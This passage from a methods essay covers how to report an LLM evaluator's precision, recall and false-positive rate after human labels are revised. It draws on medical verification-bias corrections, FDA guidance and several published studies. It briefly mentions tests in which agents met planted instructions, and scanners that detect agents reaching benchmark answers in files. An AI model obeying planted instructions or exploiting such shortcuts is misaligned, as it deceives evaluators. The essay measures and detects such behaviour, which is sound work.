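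The first search also flagged only 16 of the 27 final cases in which agents pointed out a planted instruction. These recall figures are probably still too high, because the second search selected messages by their wording rather than at random, and Dhuri read the results after learning which agents had received which file. Nobody read the remaining 16 of the 45 messages about destructive actions. If all 16 also asked for confirmation, the first search's recall would be 7/44, or 16%. A random sample of those 16 would have given an estimate for the group, and reading them all would have taken little longer.

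### Filling in missing labels by calculation

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises when a patient's test result affects whether, or how, anyone checks the diagnosis. Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues (2010), in *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased*, describe a cancer screening trial in which both screening tests missed the same 81 of 335 cancers. Those 81 also went unnoticed during the usual year of follow-up, and the investigators found them only because they had planned a longer follow-up. With the usual year alone, they would have counted 254 cancers instead of 335 and overestimated each test's sensitivity by about 32%.

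*Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) reviews the corrections for unchecked cases. The best-known, by Begg and Greenes, estimates how many unchecked patients have the disease from the results of those who were checked. If 10% of the checked patients with a negative test turn out to have the disease, the method assumes that 10% of the unchecked patients with a negative test have it too. This is fair only if chance alone decided which patients with a negative test were checked.

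One study in the review tested a simple arm-movement test for ruling out elbow fractures. Patients with a positive result were due an X-ray, and those with a negative result were due a follow-up phone call. But 181 patients with a negative result also had an X-ray, which made them an accidental audit sample. When de Groot and colleagues used these patients to correct the results, the share of negative results that were right fell below the 97% that doctors wanted. If doctors had X-rayed these patients because something looked wrong, however, the sample would contain too many fractures, and the correction would be too severe.

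A disagreement review completely violates the method's assumption, because the original label helps decide which transcripts people reread. Suppose the team had reread all 22 disagreements and found that ten of the 14 disputed flags and five of the eight apparent misses were real fails. Applying Begg and Greenes to the evaluator's verdict alone would treat these disputed transcripts as typical of the rest, and so count 10/14 of all 36 flags and 5/8 of all 164 unflagged transcripts as fails. That gives about 26 flagged fails and 103 missed ones, for an absurd recall of 20%.

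The method works if the team applies it separately to each combination of evaluator verdict and original label, and reads a random sample from every group it doesn't read in full. This is the same calculation as the weighted audit. The team can't apply it to the 156 agreed passes without reading some of them.

Multiple imputation is a more flexible version. It predicts each missing label from everything known about the case, such as its length or the type of task. Repeating the prediction several times shows how uncertain it is. De Groot and colleagues recommend corrections of this kind even when few labels are missing. But the standard methods assume that the recorded information accounts for which cases people checked, and nobody can confirm this from the data.

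The review also warns against combining two reference standards as if they were interchangeable, as the team's revised labels do. An audit reduces the problem only if its reviewers apply the same guidelines with the same care as the people who reread the disputed flags.

### Estimating accuracy when no label is certain

A latent class model treats the true label of every case as unknown. It estimates the fail rate and each rater's error rates from how often the raters agree and disagree. This sounds like a way to avoid the audit, but two raters don't provide enough information. Two quite different explanations fit the original counts of 22, 14, 8 and 156 perfectly:

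- the labellers never make mistakes, 15% of the transcripts are fails, and the evaluator's recall is 73.3%;
- the evaluator never makes mistakes, 18% of the transcripts are fails, and its recall is 100%.

A third rater makes the model solvable. Three raters can give eight combinations of labels, which provide seven independent proportions, and there are seven unknowns (the overall fail rate, plus two error rates for each rater). The usual version must also assume that the raters' mistakes are independent given the true label. Estimating the unknowns uses all seven proportions, so the data can't test that assumption. If some fails are so subtle that all three raters pass them, the model will count those transcripts as passes.

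The same assumption gives an estimate for the running example. If the revisions are right, the evaluator flagged 32 real fails, of which the labellers originally caught 22, or 69%. If the labellers caught the same share of the fails that the evaluator missed, then the eight they caught imply about 11.6 such fails in total, so both the evaluator and the labellers missed about 3.6. Recall is then 32/43.6, or 73.3%, which follows algebraically to be exactly the recall on the original labels.

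The original recall is right if the labellers' mistakes are independent of the evaluator's and all 30 of their original fails are real. In practice, different readers tend to misjudge the same transcripts, which would make true recall lower. The audit's estimate of 6.2 missed fails is consistent with this, although 3.6 is well within its interval.

### Limits when no audit is possible

Sometimes nobody can reread the transcripts, for example because the team has deleted them for privacy. The team can still calculate the best and worst cases. If all 30 of the original fails are real, recall is between 16.3% (32/196) and 80.0%, depending on how many of the 156 agreed passes are really fails. But nobody can reread those 30 either, and if their labels are also in doubt, recall could be anywhere from 5.7% (10/174) to 100%, and precision from 27.8% to 88.9%. These wider limits need no assumption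 about the unread transcripts, but they are too wide to be very useful.

The team can narrow these bounds by stating assumptions. If it accepts the 30 original fails as real and assumes that at most 5% of the agreed passes are actually fails, recall is at least 66.9%. It should give a reason for choosing 5%, such as the result of an earlier audit with the same labellers and guidelines.

Still assuming the 30 original fails are real, the team can also calculate how many of the agreed passes would have to be fails to overturn a claim. The claim that recall is at least 75% fails if three of the 156 agreed passes (1.9%) are really fails. Few people would be confident that experienced labellers and a language model share fewer mistakes than that. By contrast, the false-positive rate would stay below 5% even if half of the agreed passes were fails, because the evaluator would still have only four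 false positives among about 82 real passes. The audit therefore matters far more for recall than for the false-positive rate.

### How label errors affect a corrected fail rate

Teams often validate an evaluator so that they can run it on transcripts that nobody will label. The share that it flags isn't the share that fail, since it misses some fails and flags some passes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend an adjustment that Rogan and Gladen devised in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. The flags come from two sources:

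flag rate = fail rate × recall + (1 − fail rate) × false-positive rate.

Solving this for the fail rate gives

fail rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate).

If the evaluator flags 10% of a new batch, the fail rate corrected for the evaluator's errors depends heavily on which labels the team used to measure those errors.

| Labels used to measure errors | Recall | False-positive rate | Corrected fail rate |
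|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.3% | 8.2% | 2.7% |
| Revised | 80.0% | 2.5% | 9.7% |
| Revised, with audit weighting | 69.2% | 2.6% | 11.1% |

Changing ten labels among the first 200 transcripts more than triples the estimated number of fails in a batch of 10,000 transcripts, from about 270 with the original labels to about 970 with the revised ones.

Almost all of this comes from the false-positive rate. If the evaluator flags 8.2% of passes, false alarms account for most of a 10% flag rate. If it flags 2.5%, they account for only about a quarter. With a flag rate of 8%, the estimated fail rate would be slightly negative using the original labels and 7.1% using the revised ones.

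Lee and colleagues also give a confidence interval that accounts for the limited number of human labels. For a batch of 10,000, their formula gives 0% to 8.4% with the original labels and 5.7% to 13.0% with the revised ones. Each interval excludes the other's central estimate. Both intervals are calculated as if the human labels were true, so they don't account for the possibility that the team has chosen the wrong set. The audit adds its own uncertainty, because the corrected fail rate rises from 9.9% to 14.4% as the share of fails among the agreed passes rises from 0.5% to 13.7%.

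For a fixed labelling budget, the researchers suggest running a small pilot to see which kind of error is more common, then dividing the remaining labels accordingly. With the revised error rates and a 10% flag rate, their approximation gives roughly three labelled passes for every fail. The team has four passes for every fail, so its 200 transcripts are already close to the recommended mix, and adding labels would help less than determining which existing ones are correct.

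The correction also assumes that the evaluator catches the same share of fails, and wrongly flags the same share of passes, in the new batch as in the labelled transcripts. It still works if the fail rate changes, unlike the simpler method of multiplying the number of flags by precision and adding an allowance for misses. That method assumes that a flag in the new batch is as likely to be right as before, but flags are less likely to be right when fails are rarer. With the original labels, it therefore gives a fail rate of 10.5%, where the correction gives 2.7%.

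But the evaluator's error rates may also differ in the new batch. If the agent's false claims have become subtler since the team labelled the 200 transcripts, recall will be lower in the new batch and the corrected rate will be too low. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, which helps if the mix of those groups has changed. If the agent is failing in new ways, the team needs to label transcripts from the new batch, including some that the evaluator passed.

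## Which figures to report, and what published studies did

After a disagreement review, a blind review and an audit, the team has several versions of each score. It must choose which one to put in the abstract, because many readers will see only that one. Companies that sell medical tests face the same choice, and US guidance for them is much stricter than the practice in the AI studies discussed below.

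### "Sensitivity" or "agreement"

The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives nonbinding advice to companies that want to market a test. A company can report sensitivity and specificity if it compared the new test with a reference standard, which is the best available method for establishing whether someone has the condition and does not use the new test's result. Otherwise, the company should do the same calculations but call the results positive percent agreement and negative percent agreement.

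Under this rule, the team would report the evaluator's 73.3% recall on the original labels as 73.3% (22/30) positive agreement with the labellers, and its 8.2% false-positive rate as 91.8% (156/170) negative agreement. In the FDA's view, precision is unavailable because nobody knows which subjects really have the condition. The team can still report that the labellers had failed 22 of the 36 flagged transcripts, as long as it doesn't call the other 14 flags wrong.

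The FDA leaves the question of whether human labels count as a reference standard to opinion and practice among doctors, laboratories and regulators. Careful expert labels might qualify if there is no better method. But a team that has just overturned ten of its own labels will struggle to argue that the original set qualifies. The revised set doesn't qualify, because the evaluator's flags determined which labels the team reopened.

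A test's agreement with an imperfect comparison test can change even when the test itself hasn't. The FDA shows this by adding people without the condition to its example of 220 subjects while keeping the error rates of both tests the same.

| | 51 of 220 have the condition | 51 of 727 have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| True sensitivity | 86.3% (44/51) | 86.3% (44/51) |
| Positive percent agreement | 90.9% (40/44) | 76.8% (43/56) |

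In the larger group, the comparison test wrongly calls 16 healthy people positive, up from four. The new test correctly calls 12 of those 16 negative, but each of the 12 is counted as a miss. Positive agreement therefore falls from almost 5 points above the true sensitivity to more than 9 points below it. A team that measures its evaluator on two batches with different fail rates could see a similar drop and waste time looking for a fault in the evaluator.

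The FDA considers it unnecessary to retest disputed results, but companies may do so. Those that do should publish the outcomes in a separate table and leave the original counts unchanged. They should not recalculate sensitivity, specificity or even agreement from the changed results. If the deciding test is a reference standard, the separate table shows which of the two original tests was right more often, but repeating either original test does not show this.

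For transcripts, that last point applies to rerunning the evaluator, but it is probably too pessimistic about human labellers. A labeller who overlooked line 40 of a log may well notice it on a second reading.

The FDA accepts a design in which the company applies the reference standard to every disagreement and to a random sample of agreements, then adjusts the estimates for the sampling. This is the same design as the weighted audit. Companies should also report results as both fractions and percentages, with 95% intervals, and account for every subject they left out. If a test can return an unclear result, one option is to calculate the scores twice, counting those results first as positive and then as negative. The same method would work for an evaluator that can answer "unsure".

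### Investigating disagreements without changing the scores

Esteban, Salar-Vidal and colleagues (2023) followed this approach in *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study for FDA authorisation. The panel uses PCR to test joint fluid for 31 organisms or groups of organisms and eight antibiotic-resistance genes. It takes about an hour, whereas a negative culture takes at least three days. The researchers tested 1,544 samples from 13 sites in the United States and Europe.

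They report sensitivity and specificity for the organisms, which they compared with culture, and percent agreement for the resistance genes, which they compared with other PCR tests followed by sequencing. Overall sensitivity for the organisms was 90.5%, and specificity was 99.6%.

The researchers then investigated the disagreements, mostly with additional PCR tests.

| | Results | Culture or other comparison confirmed | Panel confirmed | Unresolved |
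|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel negative, comparison positive | 20 | 14 | 2 | 4 |
| Panel positive, comparison negative | 79 | 0 | 76 | 3 |

In both cases where the panel was right to be negative, the laboratory had misidentified the organism that it grew.

The investigation supported the panel in 76 of the 79 apparent false positives. Esteban and colleagues published these outcomes but left the scores unchanged, so the scores in the paper match those in the instructions for the cleared test.

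From the published counts, we can estimate how much higher the reported accuracy would have been if the study had revised its labels. Four of the 76 confirmed results concern resistance genes, so a revision would have added 72 organisms to the true positives and removed two misses. Sensitivity would have risen from 90.5% to about 94%, and the share of the panel's detections that counted as correct would have risen from a little over 70% to about 99%. These figures are approximate, partly because the text gives 70 false positives for organisms while the table of investigations implies 75. The further tests also used PCR, so they may share some of the panel's errors.

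The published list also shows that culture grew 75 organisms the panel isn't designed to detect, 38 of them *Staphylococcus epidermidis*. The researchers did not count these as misses, which is reasonable for judging whether the panel does what its makers intended. Counting them would lower sensitivity to about 67%. A doctor who wants to know how often the panel finds the cause of an infection needs this lower figure, and can calculate it from the list.

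### An exam study that revised both sets of grades

AlGhamdi (2026), in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, tested Anthropic's coding agent on handwritten papers from a computer graphics exam at a Saudi university. AlGhamdi, who taught the course, graded 35 papers before the AI graded any, which is a good blind design. The main agreement results come from 20 of those papers.

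AlGhamdi then compared the two sets of grades. On the 20 papers, 116 of 440 item grades differed by at least half a mark, and AlGhamdi reread these against the marking scheme, with both grades known. About 100 stayed as they were. The log of the review lists 19 items:

- on eight, AlGhamdi raised the human grade to match the AI's;
- on three, all parts of one student's drawing, AlGhamdi raised the human grade for a reason unrelated to the AI's grade;
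- on seven, AlGhamdi replaced the AI's grade with the human one;
- on one, both grades stayed the same.

Of the 18 changes, 16 made the two grades identical and one halved the gap between them. The remaining change made two matching grades differ, which shows that AlGhamdi wasn't simply removing disagreements.

Some of the AI's errors were obvious. For example, it awarded the mark to a student who had circled the right answer, crossed it out and circled a wrong one. But a reliability study is supposed to count such mistakes. Correcting a human grade improves the answer key, but correcting the AI's grade changes the output under test, so the comparison no longer describes what the AI did.

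All the main agreement results use the grades after these changes. The abstract reports a correlation of 0.97, a mean absolute error of 0.85 marks out of 20 and an average AI grade 0.68 marks above the human one. The methods and limitations sections mention the revision, but the abstract doesn't.

For the original grades on the same 20 papers, AlGhamdi gives only the average difference, 1.13 marks. The mean absolute error can't be smaller than the average difference, so it was at least 1.13 before the revision. According to the log, the changes raised the human grades by 5.5 marks in total and lowered the AI's by 3.5, a combined average of 0.45 marks per paper. The original error was therefore at most 1.30, which is the revised error of 0.85 plus 0.45.

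| Grades compared | AI above human, on average | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Original AI, original human | 1.13 marks | 1.13 to 1.30 marks |
| Original AI, revised human | about 0.86 marks | 0.86 to 1.03 marks |
| Revised AI, revised human (published) | 0.68 marks | 0.85 marks |

The revision also helps to explain why the AI's grades exceeded the human grades by more on the other 15 papers than on the first 20. On those 15, where AlGhamdi changed no grades, the AI's first run averaged 1.18 marks above the human grades, with a mean absolute error of 1.45 and a correlation of 0.95. On the first 20, the difference was 1.13 before the revision and 0.68 after it. AlGhamdi cautions against comparing 1.18 with 0.68 because the two samples contain different papers with different score distributions. With so few papers, the closeness of 1.13 and 1.18 could be luck, but the revision looks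 like the simpler explanation for the gap.

The study reports agreement on untouched grades, but only for the 15 papers in a secondary analysis. Those figures would have been better for the abstract. Half a mark matters in this exam, since 46 of the 60 AI grade reports were flagged for human review, mostly because the total was within two marks of a grade boundary.

AlGhamdi keeps the blind grading spreadsheet private to protect students, but lists the AI's grades and the revised human grades among the files in a public repository. A reader could probably recover the remaining figures, the correlation and item-by-item agreement before the revision, by putting the original grades from the log back into those files. The reader would need the log of 19 items in the paper's appendix, because an earlier version listed only 14.

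### Labels made with the evaluator's output in view

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set that, unlike the exam study's, has no original labels to go back to. The team built "scanners", language models that read transcripts of AI agents at work and look for four kinds of flaw in the benchmark, such as a task whose answer the agent can find in a file.

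Human graders scored each transcript from 0 (no evidence of a flaw) to 3 (a flaw that affects whether agents pass), and a score of 2 or more counts as a violation. The graders worked without the scanners' output on the development set, which the researchers used to improve the scanners' prompts, but could see it on the test set.

The difference between the two sets may not be the effect of seeing the output. The table gives weighted kappa, a version of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

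| Flaw | GPT-5.4, development | GPT-5.4, test | Claude Sonnet 4.6, development | Claude Sonnet 4.6, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can reach the answer | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Unclear answer format | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| Answer is guessable | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Tools don't work | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

Agreement was higher on the test set than on the development set in seven of the eight comparisons. We would expect this if the output swayed the graders, but we might also see it if the test set were easier. Each set includes three benchmarks that the other lacks. The researchers also chose transcripts differently, drawing them at random for the development set but aiming for 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark for the test set.

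Prompt tuning should have had the opposite effect, because the researchers adjusted the prompts to make the scanners do better on the development set. The gap might therefore understate the graders' tendency to follow the scanners, or it might be unrelated to that tendency. Recall doesn't show which is true. Measured against the graders, it was lower on the test set for Sonnet on all four flaws and higher for GPT-5.4 on three of them.

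To isolate the effect, the researchers would have to randomly assign transcripts from the same set to graders who see the output and graders who don't.

GPT-5.4 flagged 133 of the reviewed test transcripts for giving the agent access to the answer, and the graders rejected 81 of those flags. They also rejected 46 of its 55 flags for broken tools. If the graders had relied heavily on the scanner, its measured precision would be much higher.

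It also made sense to show graders the scanners' output. Mohl and colleagues report that the scanners found some flaws that would have been difficult or impossible for graders to find on their own. With wholly blind labels, those discoveries would have counted as false alarms. Labeling each case blind, then again with the output visible, would have preserved both judgments but required more reading.

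The paper gives the counts behind each score, so readers can check part of the calculation. For access to the answer, GPT-5.4 caught 52 of the 62 violations that the graders confirmed, or 84%. The published recall is 70% because the researchers weighted the sample to allow for the transcripts that nobody read. That correction is sound, and many studies omit it. But readers can't calculate how often the model agreed with unassisted graders on the test set.

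### When a model supplies the new labels

Some original answer keys come from a language model. MedCalc-Bench asks models to calculate medical scores, such as a patient's risk of bleeding, from clinical notes. Its makers used GPT-4 to extract the facts from each note and scripts to add up the score. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) checked the 1,047 test labels in three stages.

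Gemini 2.5 Pro first checked each original label for errors. It ran five times on each case, and a label counted as a likely error if at least four runs found a significant mistake. The same model then calculated new labels from only the note and the question, and again four of five runs had to agree. Finally, three physicians among the paper's authors worked through 50 cases without seeing either label, although according to the methods section they recalculated the score from scratch only "in most of these".

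The physicians agreed with the new label in 74% of the 50 cases and with the original in 20%. They could not see which label was which, so they can't have favoured the new ones on purpose. But the researchers drew the 50 from the cases where the two labels disagreed most. The result is good evidence that the new label is usually better when the two differ widely, but it doesn't give the accuracy of either set across all 1,047 cases. That would have required random samples of both the disputed and the agreed cases.

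Ye and colleagues estimate that at least 27% of the original test labels are wrong or impossible to calculate. Physicians recalculated so few cases that this estimate must rest largely on Gemini. They also conclude that the original labels understate the accuracy of leading models by 16 to 23 percentage points. Some understatement is believable, but its size is less certain, since the new labels also disagreed with the physicians in about a quarter of the disputed cases, and other language models may make some of the same errors as Gemini.

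Two scoring decisions may also contribute. The researchers count a refusal to answer as correct when the new label is "unknown". This is sensible when a note lacks a necessary measurement, but it changes what the benchmark requires. They also exclude cases on which fewer than four runs agreed from the high-confidence labels. These cases are probably harder than average, so excluding them from the comparison would raise the models' scores even if every remaining label stayed the same.

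The researchers also trained one model on the original labels and another on the new ones. The second scored 13.5 points higher on cases with physicians' labels. This is stronger evidence for the new labels because the final score doesn't depend on Gemini's answers. But if those cases are the disputed ones, we would expect the two models to differ most on them.

### When the flag and the label answer different questions

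In the exam and MedCalc-Bench studies, the people reviewing disagreements were at least trying to answer the question the original labels were meant to answer. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, by contrast, people reviewed 25 apparent false positives and found that 22 contained a real error, but not the planted falsehood that the label recorded.

"No false alarms among 25" and "at least 22 false positives among 25" are both fair descriptions of that review. The first describes how useful the flags were to someone looking for any error, and the second how well the judge detected the planted claim. A team in this position should keep the score on the original question and publish the breakdown of the flags next to it. If it wants a score for finding errors of any kind, it also has to check the answers the judge passed for errors of any kind. Precision would rise under the broader definition, but recall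 could easily fall.

### Which figure should lead

The choice depends on how people reviewed the labels, and the team can make it before seeing any results.

| Review | Leading figure | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| Blind labels that nobody reopened | Original labels | All four counts and intervals |
| Some or all disagreements only | Original labels, described as agreement | Changes in each direction, and the revised figure |
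| Every flag, blind, with other transcripts mixed in | Blind labels for precision; original labels for recall and the false-positive rate | Original precision |
| Every disagreement and a random sample of agreements, all blind | Blind labels, weighted for the sampling | Original figures and sample sizes |
| Evaluator's output visible when people first labelled | Agreement with assisted labels, described as such | Blind labels for a random sample |
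| New definition of "fail" | Original definition, until every label follows the new one | Number of changes due to the definition |

For the second row, the main figures are those based on the original labels, even if the reviewers worked blind, because their changes could only raise the evaluator's reported accuracy. For the third row, a blind reading of all 36 flags is enough for precision but not for recall.

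The evaluator had no influence on the original labels, so a reader knows what the score against them measures. That score may still be less accurate than the revised one, as the work on chlamydia testing showed. If the team believes that the original score is unfairly low, it can run a blind review that includes cases where the evaluator and the original labels agreed. Such a review could prove the team right, which moving the revised score to the top of the report could not do.

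The FDA would leave out the revised score. That makes sense for the instructions that come with a medical test, where a doctor may take a single number at face value. It seems too strict for an evaluation report, since readers can calculate the revised score from the table of review outcomes. Including the revised score does no harm if it follows the original score and the text explains how the team chose which labels to reopen. Scores with the revised cases removed can go in an appendix, since they add little after a one-sided review.

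The abstract should also include the leading figure, because readers who copy the score from there may not see the paper's later account of the revision.

### Wording the claim

Suppose the team in the running example combines the results of its blind review and its audit. The blind review found six fails among the 14 disputed flags, and the audit found two among 50 agreed passes. The reviewer confirmed every other original label.

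| | Original labels | First revision, flags visible | Blind review | Blind review with audit weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 61.1% | 88.9% | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| Recall | 73.3% | 80.0% | 77.8% | 66.3% |
| False-positive rate | 8.2% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 5.1% |

The last column leads, because this review covered every disagreement and sampled the large group of agreements.

A claim survives if it holds on the original labels, after the blind review and after the audit. The team could claim that the evaluator flags fewer than one in ten acceptable transcripts:

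> After a blind review and an audit of unflagged transcripts, we estimate that the evaluator flags 5.1% of transcripts that should pass. On our original labels, the figure was 8.2% (14/170, 95% interval 5–13%). Both estimates are below 10%, but the interval for the original labels extends above 10%.

The team also wanted to claim a false-positive rate of at most 5%. This partly survives. The rate is close to 5%, but the team can't say that it is within the limit:

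> We estimate a false-positive rate of 5.1%, slightly above our limit of 5%. The rate was 8.2% on our original labels and 2.5% after a first revision, but the people who made that revision knew which transcripts the evaluator had flagged. We therefore claim a rate of about 5%, but not that the evaluator meets the limit.

The claim that precision is at least 80% fails:

> The evaluator did not reach the 80% precision we required before acting on its flags without a human check. A reviewer who could not see its verdicts confirmed 28 of its 36 flags (77.8%, 95% interval 62–88%). Our original labels agreed with 22 of the 36 (61.1%). Precision was above 80% only when measured against labels we changed after seeing the evaluator's flags. The interval includes 80%, so a larger test might give a different answer. Until we run one, a person will check every flag.
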